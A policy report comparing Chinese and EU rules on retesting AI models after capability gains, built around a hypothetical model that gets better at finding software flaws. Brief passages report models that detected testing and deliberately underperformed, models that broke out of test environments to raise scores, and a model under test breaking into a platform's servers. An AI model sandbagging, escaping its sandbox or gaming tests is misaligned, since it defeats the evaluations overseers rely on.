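The amended Cybersecurity Law, in effect since January 2026, is binding, but its new article on AI mostly describes what the state will do, such as supporting research and strengthening the monitoring and assessment of risks. It doesn't specify when a developer must retest a model.

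The 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets China's policy priorities for 2026 to 2030, calls for "full AI lifecycle risk management", with safety monitoring, early warning and emergency response. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) notes that the plan also promises to strengthen algorithm registration and security assessments. Five-year plans shape the budgets and priorities of government agencies, so this wording may well lead to new rules. But the plan does not itself require companies to do any testing, and the only specific AI risks it names are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches, which all fit the older concern with content and personal data.

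The most detailed document is the AI Safety Governance Framework from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. TC260 has published a new version every September since 2024. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes TC260 as China's most influential AI standards body and the second version as a comprehensive statement of how Chinese experts see the risks. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, that version introduced principles for grading risks and expanded the measures covering the whole lifecycle.

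TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026, comes much closer to addressing a gain like Alder's. It covers the development of models as well as the services built on them. It grades risk by a system's intelligence, use and scale, so a model could in principle move to a higher grade by becoming more capable. The listed risks include AI that lets unskilled people carry out complex cyberattacks, and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that begin attacks while pursuing a legitimate goal. In the preface, TC260 warns that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, and asks whether people could lose the ability to predict and control the speed and direction of progress.

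The framework also describes models that detected they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, and others that broke out of a test environment into real systems to raise their scores. If a model hides an ability, even a repeated test may miss it, which makes late discovery more likely. The framework is very different from the rules that began with Toutiao because none of these concerns depends on a new kind of product.

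The intended timing of tests also differs. Li Yangchun, of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, described an approach in which testers change the content and scope of their tests as the technology develops and combine periodic assessments with emergency ones. Companies would assess themselves, outside organisations would verify the results, and regulators would carry out spot checks. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state media report on the framework, also quotes Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, as saying that China still needed regular specialist testing for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails.

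The framework is guidance. In a state television interview, reprinted by 华侨网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said that it was not mandatory but that regulators could use it to judge companies. Chinese developers therefore have a practical reason to follow it. But if the company behind Alder skipped a hacking test in the spring, the framework alone would not give a regulator the power to punish the company.

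### What "trigger-based regulation" means

The Five-Year Plan also calls for exploring new methods such as "sandbox regulation" and "trigger-based regulation" (触发式监管). A sandbox is a controlled trial in which a company can test a new technology under supervision, often with some rules relaxed. Chinese scholars use "trigger-based regulation" in a narrower sense than this report has used "trigger" so far, although the name suggests a way to catch unnoticed capability gains.

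Huang and Qin (2026), two scholars at the Beijing party school, give the fullest explanation in *技术平权视角下适应新业态发展的新型监管方式研究*, a study of electric cars. They propose that regulators monitor a technology through data and set thresholds for accidents, complaints, defects and intellectual property infringements. Regulators would leave companies alone below the thresholds. Once a company crossed one, they would respond in steps: a warning, a deadline for repairs, a product recall and finally penalties.

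Suppose a regulator warns a manufacturer when one of its car models has more than five battery fires a year per 100,000 cars. This works reasonably well when accidents are frequent enough to count and investigators can trace them to a product, but it would work badly for Alder. Its users might complain less after its training in the spring because their spreadsheets had improved, while the victims of a break-in might never learn that the attacker had used Alder. The method also requires some harm to happen first, which is a serious weakness if a single incident could be disastrous.

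Huang and Qin reserve trigger-based regulation for mature technologies with well-understood risks. They would put fast-changing technologies, such as advanced self-driving systems, in sandboxes. They also caution that their conclusions still need testing in other industries, including AI.

The idea has an advantage over a product-based rule because the regulator watches continuously instead of waiting for a launch. If regulators monitored a model's score on a regular hacking test, a score that crossed the threshold would reveal a gain before anyone was harmed. That would amount to a capability threshold. Huang and Qin don't propose one, and the plan briefly calls for exploring the method but doesn't say what regulators would measure.

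### The general AI law

China still has no general AI law. In March 2026, the Standing Committee of China's legislature, the National People's Congress, promised to strengthen "legislative research" on AI, in almost the same words as a year earlier. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* concluded that a comprehensive law was not imminent and that legislators would more likely keep adding AI provisions to existing laws, as they had with the Cybersecurity Law. However, the justice minister also pledged in March to speed up research and legislation on AI.

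The government sounded more urgent by the autumn. On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, announced that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole AI lifecycle. Agencies would regularly review how the rules were working and revise outdated ones. Developers and operators would have to manage risks better and disclose safety incidents and vulnerabilities. Transition periods and sandboxes for particular industries would ease the burden on companies.

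Wang's statement appears in *美媒：中国正在给狂奔的人工智能装上“安全阀”* (2026), an article on the news site Phoenix (凤凰网). The article links the timing to incidents earlier in the year, including one in which an OpenAI model under test broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Phoenix drew that connection itself, and Wang may have had other reasons. If Phoenix is right, the warning came from a model's behaviour during a test, whereas it had taken a popular product to prompt the earlier rules.

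However, Wang gave no date for a draft law in Phoenix's account, and "AI legislation" could mean several smaller measures. Wang also promised to regulate "key application scenarios", which leaves room for China to continue its older method and write more rules about particular uses.

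## What must a Chinese provider do when the model behind its service changes?

China has no general AI law yet, so the duties of a company that retrains the model behind a chatbot are spread across four regulations and a national standard. Some of these require a new assessment after a change, but the regulations mostly require it when a service gains a new function or more influence over the public. The tests in the standard deal mainly with the content of a model's answers.

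### The triggering clauses

The oldest of the four regulations dates from 2018, when the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security wrote rules on security assessments for online services in general. DigiChina's *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (2018) is an English translation. Under Article 3, a provider must assess its own service when:

- it launches a service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, or adds a function that can;
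- new technology changes the service so much that this influence changes in a major way;
- a marked rise in the number of users has the same effect;
- illegal or harmful information spreads, showing that the existing safeguards are too weak;
- officials at city level or above order an assessment in writing.

A provider that adds a function or new technology must submit its report before the change goes online. In the last three cases, a provider has 30 working days to submit the report.

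The clause on new technology comes closest to covering a capability gain, but it has two conditions. The service must undergo a major change in its functions, technical methods or resources, and this must lead to major changes in its "public opinion properties or social mobilization capacity". Alder's spring training might meet the first condition, but getting better at finding software flaws would not meet the second.

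Officials could still order an assessment in writing, if they somehow learned of the gain. Article 5 lists what the provider would then have to examine. It starts with the control of security risks in general, but its eight specific items are about running an online platform: staffing, checking users' identities, keeping activity logs, blocking harmful information, protecting personal data, handling complaints, helping internet regulators, and helping the police. A provider could complete all eight without finding out what its model can do.

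The 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms relies on notification. Article 24 of the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (DigiChina, 2022) requires a provider with influence over public opinion to file details of its service and algorithm, including a self-assessment, within 10 working days of starting the service. If the filed information changes, the provider must update it within 10 working days, but it can do so without testing anything. Retraining may well count as a change, because the online form asks about the algorithm's data and model.

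Article 8 of the same regulation requires providers to review their algorithms, models, data and results "regularly", even without a launch or change. This is the right kind of duty for catching a gain like Alder's, but the article doesn't say how often to review, and the forbidden models it gives as examples are ones that lead users into addiction or overspending. A provider that ignores Article 8 or Article 24 faces a warning. If it refuses to correct the violation, or the case is serious, the fine is between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan, very little for a large technology company.

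The deep synthesis regulation comes closest to a pure product trigger. Article 20, in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), requires providers to carry out a security assessment when they put "new products, usages, or functions online" that can influence the public. Improving an existing function is not listed. If Alder's developer added a button for checking the security of code, that new function would trigger an assessment only if it had some bearing on public opinion. Article 15 also requires periodic reviews, again without setting an interval.

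Article 17 of the 2023 measures on generative AI refers providers to the existing rules on security assessment and algorithm filing, including the duty to report changes, and adds no new trigger. Xie and Zhao (2023), two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, note in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* that the article mentions only "relevant state regulations", so the assessments may go beyond those in the 2018 rules. They add that the CAC, the police and the industry ministry all run assessments, which companies easily confuse.

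### Which services are covered

All four clauses depend on a phrase translated as "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities". The 2018 rules give examples instead of a definition: forums, blogs, chat rooms, short videos, live streaming, mini-apps, and any other service that lets the public express opinions or can move people to take part in a particular activity.

Lawyers advise companies to read the phrase broadly, even though a private conversation with a chatbot doesn't look much like a forum. According to Xie and Zhao, a service may qualify just because its audience is open and unspecified, or because users can post comments. In *China's New AI Regulations* (2023), a briefing for clients, the international law firm Latham & Watkins warned that the phrase could cover almost all online information services.

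The 2023 measures have a second condition, which excludes more. They apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company or university that develops generative AI, or uses it internally, is outside them as long as it doesn't offer the service to the public. This exclusion has limits:

- Selling only to businesses is not always enough. If a business customer uses the model to serve the public, for example on a help desk, regulators may well treat the service as public.
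- Calling a release a test does not exempt it, particularly once it has many users.
- A company that builds its own service on someone else's model through an API can count as a provider too.

The measures would therefore cover Alder if anyone in China could sign up for it. They probably wouldn't apply if the company sold it only to firms whose staff used it for their own letters. They also wouldn't apply to an unreleased model, even one that was very good at hacking.

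### Filing and registration

Companies often confuse algorithm filing, model filing and registration. Algorithm filing is done online under Article 24. Model filing is a more demanding process that regulators developed for generative AI. Registration is a shorter route for an app that uses a model someone else has already filed.

| | Algorithm filing | Model filing | Registration |
|---|---|---|---|
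| Used for | An algorithm that recommends, ranks or generates content | A public service running on the provider's own model, or on a model it has modified | A public service that calls a filed model without modifying it |
| Safety document | Self-assessment of the algorithm | Full safety assessment report | No assessment report |
| Official review | Mainly of documents | Provincial and national, with technical tests | Local, with technical tests |
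| Total by the end of 2025 | Not comparable | 748 services | 435 apps or functions |

ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* describes algorithm filing as largely a formality and model filing as a process with several rounds of direct testing by the authorities. The totals in the table come from MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, and start in April 2024.

For model filing, a company submits an application form, its safety assessment, its terms of service, its rules for the people who labelled the training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also supplies test accounts. Guangdong province asks for ten accounts with the usual safety filters and ten without, according to *生成式人工智能服务合规备案指南* (2026), an unofficial filing guide for companies. *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide from the city of Guangzhou, also mentions both kinds. Officials can therefore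 test a model without the filters that protect ordinary users, and they would want the same access if they decided to measure its hacking ability.

### Does a new version need a new filing?

None of the triggering clauses mentions a new version of a filed model. The filing guide gives a definite rule for only one kind of change. If a company fine-tunes another developer's filed model and offers the result to the public, it must file that result as a new service. *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration*, published by AppInChina, a firm that sells market-entry services, similarly says that an app may remain eligible for registration if its prompts, workflows or user interface change but the filed model underneath does not, while a modified model is more likely to need a full filing. It advises companies that connect the model to a knowledge base to check with their local regulator.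 Better scaffolding can therefore make an app more capable while leaving it under registration, the lighter procedure.

The guide is much vaguer about developers that retrain their own filed models. It doesn't define a "major change" (重大变更), but it warns that failing to report one counts as a false filing, which carries at least the same liability as not filing at all. For maintenance after filing, it advises companies to update the keyword list and test questions, repeat internal assessments and keep the records, but it does not tell them to file each new version.

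This can lead to odd results. A start-up that fine-tuned Alder's model on tax law and offered it to the public would have to go through the full procedure, including government tests. Alder's own developer, however, could train the model on programming for months and would only have to decide whether the change was "major".

Regulators might avoid requiring a filing for every version because of the workload. DeepSeek made ten releases in nineteen months. If all 748 filed services changed their models that often, regulators would receive roughly 4,700 filings a year, more than ten times the 446 they completed in 2025. Most services surely update less often, but even a fifth of that pace would double the workload. A routine upgrade therefore probably doesn't need a new filing, although provincial offices' requirements differ and some may be stricter.

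### The national standard

The clearest duty to reassess an updated model is in a technical standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025 and was translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). Some of the companies the standard covers helped to draft it, including DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei Cloud. The "T" in its number marks it as recommended, not mandatory, but it still matters because the filing guide directs companies to base their safety assessments on it.

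Section 5.4 requires providers to have a strategy for managing safety when they update a model, and a mechanism for "organizing in-house safety assessments again after important model updates and upgrades". An assessor checks for the written mechanism and for an assessment record after each important update. The provider does the testing itself, and the section sets no deadline for it. Because the testing comes after the update, users may already have the new model.

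The standard defines seven terms, but "important" is not one of them. An update might be important because it took a lot of training, because it added a function or because test scores changed. The provider has to choose, and it has a reason to read the word narrowly. Section 5.1 mentions retesting after any update, but only as an example of what a provider may do. Section 5.3 requires regular monitoring and evaluation while the service is running, which could reveal a problem between updates if the provider were checking for that problem.

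An appendix lists 31 risks. Eight concern breaches of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion or promoting terrorism, and nine concern discrimination. Five are commercial, such as infringing intellectual property, and seven involve other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation. The last two are inaccurate answers and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

To test for the 31 risks, a provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions and updates it at least monthly. It draws at least 1,000 questions at random and has people check the model's answers, then repeats the check with keyword searches or automatic classifiers. At least 90 percent of the answers must be free of all the risks. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 percent of a sample it should answer.

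The standard's predecessor, TC260's *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), known as TC260-003, had the same duty to reassess after important updates and the same number of listed risks. Its general provisions also told providers to be cautious about AI that could deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to AI's possible use in writing malware or making biological and chemical weapons. The requirements in the 2025 standard contain no such passage. Its removal meant little loss of testing, because the compulsory assessment in TC260-003 covered only sections 5 to 8 and the passage was in section 4.

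### A filed chatbot that becomes a better hacker

Suppose Alder is a public chatbot in China, and its developer filed the model in January. After an update in late spring, Alder finds fourteen of twenty planted software flaws, up from seven. The product has no new function and no more influence over public opinion, so neither Article 3 of the 2018 rules nor Article 20 of the deep synthesis regulation requires an assessment. The developer may still have to correct its algorithm filing.

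Suppose the company is careful enough to treat the update as important and repeat the assessment under section 5.4. Its staff ask the new model 1,000 questions, and 96 percent of the answers are acceptable, the same share as in January. The company files the record, and an assessor later approves it. The company and the assessor have both followed the standard without learning that Alder is now twice as good at finding flaws.

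The company could add requests for malicious code to its question bank, because the standard's list of risks includes harm to national security and any "other content prohibited by laws". That would be worthwhile, but it would test whether Alder refuses such requests, so a model that refuses them would get the same mark whether it could have found one flaw or fourteen.

The pass rates are also too loose to catch a model that fails on a single serious risk. The answer test requires only 50 questions on "other prohibited content" in a bank of 2,000, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25. If Alder answered all 25 with working attack code and made no other mistakes, it would score 97.5 percent and pass. The refusal test requires only 20 questions on that risk in a bank of 500, or about 12 in a sample of 300. A model that answered all 12 and refused the rest would score 96 percent,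 just above the minimum.

Measuring hacking ability requires a different kind of test, like AISI's simulated network attack, in which the model has tools, a target and a large token budget. The Chinese standard's cybersecurity measures require providers to look for vulnerabilities in their own software, check models for hidden backdoors and watch for malicious inputs. These measures protect the model from attackers but don't measure how well it could attack other systems.

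### Companions and agents

The newer rule on humanlike companions has a different trigger. Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports that companion services must undergo a security assessment when they reach certain thresholds, such as one million registered users. A popular companion could therefore face an assessment without launching anything new, but the number of users is a poor guide to what a model can do. In *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*, Jia and Long (2026), of Han Kun, suggest that the draft rule's key term, emotional interaction, may need further definition.

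AI agents have had more influence on guidance than on binding tests. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* lists agents and small open-source models among the developments that led TC260 to revise its framework in 2025. The voluntary framework covers attacks by AI agents, but a company can carry out its required assessment with another TC260 document that does not.

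### Enforcement

Regulators do punish companies that never file, and the filing guide gives three examples from 2025. In Zhejiang, a face-swapping app was removed from sale because its operator had skipped the security assessment. Officials in Jiangsu found 50 websites and 42 apps that offered generative AI without filing or registering, and gave them deadlines. In Shanghai, three websites restored their AI functions after regulators had ordered them to stop, and the city's internet regulator opened its first penalty cases under the 2023 measures.

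All three examples involve services that had not completed a filing or assessment. None involves a filed service whose provider changed the model without reassessing it. Regulators may deal with such failures privately, so the lack of a published case doesn't prove that they ignore them. However, CSET doubts that the standard's stricter requirements are enforceable when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

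A missed reassessment is also much harder to spot than a missing filing. Officials can compare the apps in a store with the public list of filed services, and the deep synthesis regulation also requires app stores to check filings. After an update, Alder would still be on the list and display a valid filing number. To find out whether anyone had tested the new model, an official would have to ask the company for its internal records.

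## Why did the EU add rules for general-purpose models to a law built on uses?

While China was writing separate rules for separate services, the European Commission proposed a single law for all of AI. It wanted a "uniform legal framework" for developing, marketing and using AI, according to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)206* (2021), a copy of the proposal's opening notes. In its introduction of 21 April 2021, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021), the Commission called AI a fast-evolving family of technologies. But the duties in the proposal depended on what a system was for, and large language models, which were evolving especially fast, had no specific purpose. Legislators eventually gave these models their own chapter, though the rest of the law still sets duties by use.

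### High-risk uses and intended purpose

Legislators kept the proposal's bans and its high-risk group in the final AI Act, which lists high-risk systems in two annexes. Annex I covers products such as medical devices, lifts and toys. AI that is a safety component of such a product, or is the product itself, counts as high-risk if EU law already requires an outside body to assess the product. Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

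A provider, meaning the company that puts a system on the market under its own name, can still decide that an Annex III system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, gives the example of a system that only does preparatory work for an assessment. Regulators can overrule the provider's decision.

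Both lists depend on a system's intended purpose. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines this as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions, as described in the instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documents. A provider therefore can't avoid the high-risk rules by leaving hiring out of the manual while promoting the product to recruiters. But the definition doesn't mention what the system can do, so Alder's intended purpose stays the same however good it becomes at breaking into computers.

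### Models without a purpose

Suppose a start-up had used GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, to build a tool for filtering CVs. Under the Commission's proposal, the start-up would have been the provider of a high-risk system, responsible for the quality of training data it had never seen. OpenAI had the data and could change the model, but would have had no high-risk duties as long as it sold GPT-3 for no particular use.

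In November 2021, Slovenia, which was chairing negotiations among the EU's national governments in the Council, proposed that a general-purpose system should not fall under the law by itself. Whoever gave the system a high-risk purpose would take on the duties instead of the developer. In May 2022, France, which had taken over the chair, proposed instead that some of the high-risk requirements should apply to general-purpose systems that customers might use in high-risk ways. Ministers adopted a version of that idea on 6 December 2022, but a developer could avoid these requirements by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions.

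ChatGPT had been public for only six days when the Council adopted its position, so it can't explain why the Council took up general-purpose AI. But it made the subject far more urgent in the European Parliament, which had not yet settled its own position. In June 2023 the Parliament voted to impose duties on developers of "foundation models", its term for broadly capable models, regardless of how the models would be used. Developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks before release and register their models in an EU database.

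Opponents mainly argued that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. OpenAI had told EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, even if customers could use it in one. In June 2023, executives from more than 150 companies, including Renault, Heineken and Siemens, warned that the Parliament's text would damage Europe's competitiveness. France, Germany and Italy made a similar case that November, when negotiations were nearly over. They wanted developers of foundation models to follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first, partly to protect European start-ups such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

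Supporters of model rules replied that some faults begin in the training data and design, where a customer can't repair them. More than 50 researchers and organisations made this argument in an April 2023 policy brief, adding that developers should not be able to pass on responsibility with a standard disclaimer. Supporters also responded to the worry about start-ups by arguing that, without model rules, most small European companies would carry the whole burden because they would be building on somebody else's model.

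The objection is strongest for harms that depend on the setting, such as a biased shortlist of job applicants, because the company that builds the hiring tool knows how recruiters will use it. It is much weaker for an ability like hacking, which is passed on to every product built on the model and which no single customer has a reason to test for.

Negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Every developer of a general-purpose model has duties such as documenting the model and informing the companies that build on it, with exemptions for some open-source models. Only developers of models in the systemic-risk class must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by its research service, describes the law as regulating systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according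 to their capabilities.

Products built on general-purpose models still fall under the use-based part of the law, so some difficulties with purposes remain despite the new chapter. If a company connects a general-purpose system to a template that ranks CVs, it has given the system a high-risk purpose and becomes the provider. CERRE finds the case much less clear when a company gives all its staff a general assistant and people in the personnel department start using it to compare candidates.

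This becomes harder if a developer gives the assistant tools and the ability to plan, so that it carries out a high-risk task on its own while following a broader instruction. The Act's rule on changes of purpose assumes that somebody chose to deploy the assistant for that task, which would not be true here.

### When a high-risk system changes

Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must check that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. This check is called a conformity assessment. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, the provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, meaning a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose.

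So a gain in ability can require a new assessment even when the purpose stays the same, if it affects compliance. It is unclear how large that effect must be. The definition covers a change by which compliance "is affected", while *Recital 128* extends this to a change that "may affect" it and gives a new operating system as an example. By that standard, replacing a system's central model would surely qualify. But the Blue Guide, the EU's general guide to product law, treats software updates as maintenance when they don't affect compliance, and a provider could cite it to defend a routine upgrade.

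A provider that describes future changes in its first assessment can make them without a second one. The Act expressly allows this for systems that continue to learn after launch, as long as the provider has determined the changes in advance and documented them. Recital 128 describes such systems as automatically adapting how they work. Swapping in a newer model isn't automatic adaptation, so a vendor that does this would probably have to rely on the words "foreseen or planned" in the general definition.

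CERRE points out that providers can choose strategically how broad to make the initial assessment, because a broader one leaves room for more changes later. This could be a loophole if the plan for later changes only promises "model upgrades", which would catch no problems. But a plan that sets limits on error rates and requires a test before each update could catch more problems than a single assessment at launch.

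Even a careful plan covers only the system it was written for. CERRE imagines a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery, a second uses the score to advise on anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to decide when to alert the ward. The vendor of the first system recalibrates its model, as planned, and the scores become more accurate for elderly patients. But the same score now means something slightly different, so the other two systems may perform worse although nobody has changed them. None of the three has necessarily undergone a substantial modification.

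### Upgrading a hiring tool

Suppose a vendor uses Alder's model to build a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The vendor assesses the tool in January 2028, after the high-risk duties have begun, by testing it on 1,000 old applications that experienced recruiters have judged. The tool agrees with the recruiters on 800. In June the vendor switches to a newer version of the model. Overall agreement rises to 870, but among the 200 applicants over 50 it falls from 158 to 146, or from 79 to 73 percent.

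The tool's purpose hasn't changed, so the answer depends on the vendor's plan and on compliance. If the January assessment allowed new versions that reached at least 78 percent agreement in every age group, this version falls outside the plan, and the vendor must fix it or assess the tool again. If the plan set no limits for separate age groups, the vendor could argue that it had foreseen the upgrade, though a regulator might well reply that nobody had assessed a change of this kind.

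Without a plan, the lower accuracy for older applicants is good evidence that the upgrade affected compliance. The question is harder if agreement rises in every group. CERRE suggests looking for significant effects on performance, which could include improvements, but a vendor would ask why it should repeat an assessment because its product got better. The guidelines on substantial modification that the Commission was preparing in June 2026 need to settle this case, among others.

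If a new assessment is necessary, the vendor does it itself, since among the Annex III areas only biometrics can require an outside body. The vendor could probably reuse some of its earlier work, because under the Blue Guide companies don't need to repeat tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect.

Neither assessment would reveal that the model inside the tool had also become much better at finding software flaws. The requirements address bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, weak resistance to attack and lack of transparency, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus. As in the Chinese standard, the security requirement covers attacks on the system, not attacks that use it. This may be reasonable for a tool that accepts only CVs and job descriptions. The model's hacking ability is more dangerous when people have direct access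 to the model, and the separate chapter has to address that danger.

All of this assumes that the vendor knows about the upgrade. If the vendor uses the model through an API, the developer could change the model without changing its name. The Omnibus helps a little by amending Article 25 to require the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its AI model to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. It also adds fines for breaches. The article doesn't specifically require notice of each new version, so a sensible vendor would add that to the contract.

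### Monitoring after launch

Providers of high-risk systems must also carry out post-market monitoring, which means collecting and reviewing information from a system's use to see whether it needs correcting. This duty continues whether or not anything has changed. In the hiring example, a vendor that tracked rejections by age might notice the problem in July even if it had skipped the test in June.

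Monitoring works less well for abilities that ordinary use doesn't bring out. Recruiters ask the tool to rank applicants, so the vendor would learn nothing from their records about whether it can hack. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027. The template will be voluntary, because the Omnibus removed the Commission's power to impose one.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose each of ten updates lowers the tool's accuracy for older applicants by one percentage point. A vendor could call each update routine, even though the total drop is larger than the one in June. CERRE suggests that regulators could require a periodic check on whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification. It also recommends keeping routine updates outside the rules so that companies aren't discouraged from improving their systems. Apple,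 Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared. They would benefit from the second recommendation, but the periodic check would add to their costs.

### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, which postponed them, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for Annex III were due to begin. The EU said it postponed them mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time.

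| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI-made sexual images of people without their consent and on child abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, originally due in August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for Annex I products, originally due in August 2027 |

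The delay also increases the number of older systems that may never have to comply. A vendor that puts a hiring tool on the market before 2 December 2027 can keep selling it without meeting the high-risk rules unless its design changes significantly after that date. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.) A new model may well count as a significant design change, but the text doesn't define that term. A vendor that only let the old model reason for longer would have a good argument that the design hadn't changed.

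In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) dismisses the Omnibus reform as more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has mainly gained time. Raposo's concern is overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems rather than missed capability gains. But calling the reform cosmetic is fair on capability gains too, because it leaves the definitions of intended purpose and substantial modification unchanged.

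The new bans cover systems intended to produce the forbidden images, and systems whose training, capabilities or functions make such images a foreseeable and reproducible result, unless the provider has adequate safeguards. A general image generator can therefore fall under the bans because of what it can do. Legislators wrote them after "nudification" apps had spread widely, so here too the rules followed a visible product.

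### New functions on large platforms

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, also has a trigger that depends on launches. Its strictest duties fall on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, these companies must assess the risks of their services every year, including risks of harm to children, public health and elections. They must also do so before they deploy a function likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

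In April 2024, TikTok launched the app TikTok Lite in France and Spain. It gave users points for watching and liking videos and for inviting friends, which they could exchange for rewards such as gift vouchers. On 17 April the Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to hand over its risk assessment, and TikTok missed the deadline. On 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings because it suspected that TikTok had launched the rewards programme without first assessing whether it was addictive, particularly for children. It also threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself two days later, and in August it made a binding commitment to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently.

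A trigger tied to new functions can work quickly. Officials went from their first request to a permanent withdrawal in less than four months, without having to prove that the app had harmed anyone. But the company had apparently not done the assessment in advance, as the law required, and the rule worked only because everyone could see the launch. The app was new, it had its own name, and its advertising was all about the rewards.

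TikTok could also have made its ordinary app harder to put down by retraining the recommendation algorithm. Lawyers could argue over whether that was a new function, but only if somebody outside the company had noticed it. Otherwise the change would go unexamined until the next annual assessment, possibly for most of a year. The annual assessment is still a useful backstop, and the European Union now intends it to be the starting point for assessing AI built into very large platforms and search engines. It would eventually reveal a more addictive algorithm, but would be much less likely to reveal a chatbot's progress at hacking unless the company treated that as one of the risks of its service.

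## Do training-compute thresholds catch what application rules miss?

The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models applies to models regardless of their intended purpose, so it can cover Alder even if nobody uses the model to rank job applicants. The chapter's strictest duties depend mainly on how much computation went into training the model. But a compute threshold catches a later gain only if the training behind it pushes the model's total over the threshold, and some large gains need little or no training.

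### Why regulators chose compute

A regulator who wants to examine powerful models before release needs a measure that is available early, such as training compute, since developers must reserve the chips before they start training. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines describe two ways to estimate it. A developer can multiply the number of chips by how long they will run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they will reach. For example, 10,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40 percent of that speed for 23 days, perform about 8 × 10^24 operations. For some large language models, the developer can instead multiply the number of weights by the number of training tokens, and then by six. A model with 100 billion weights and 13.3 trillion training tokens also needs about 8 × 10^24 operations.

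Models have also tended to become more capable as training compute has grown. Researchers have found "scaling laws", in which a model's prediction errors fall in a regular pattern as its training compute increases. Specific abilities appear less predictably. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, whose early versions could barely do arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. A regulator who knows a model's training compute can therefore guess how capable it is overall, but not which new abilities it will have.

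*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes a detailed case for using training compute as the measure. Compute is easy to calculate, and a developer who cuts it to escape the rules will usually end up with a weaker model. Companies that rent out chips can confirm how much compute a customer used without learning how the model works. Using more compute also costs more, so a threshold spares small developers. No university laboratory will cross a threshold of 10^25 operations by accident. An A100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed, so reaching 10^25 in a week would take about 53,000 of them.

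Heim and Koessler want regulators to use the threshold as a first filter. Developers of models above it would have to notify the government and test those models, and the results would determine which safeguards each model needs. Regulators could also require some precautions from the start, as long as they could lift any that the tests showed were unnecessary.

### How the link has loosened

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that training-compute thresholds are shortsighted. According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), she objects that the relationship between training compute and risk is not stable, and that more compute does not always mean more risk. Part of the reason is that developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research suggesting that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling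 training compute every nine months. If that pace has held for the three years since negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP then would take about 6 × 10^23 now, a sixteenth as much.

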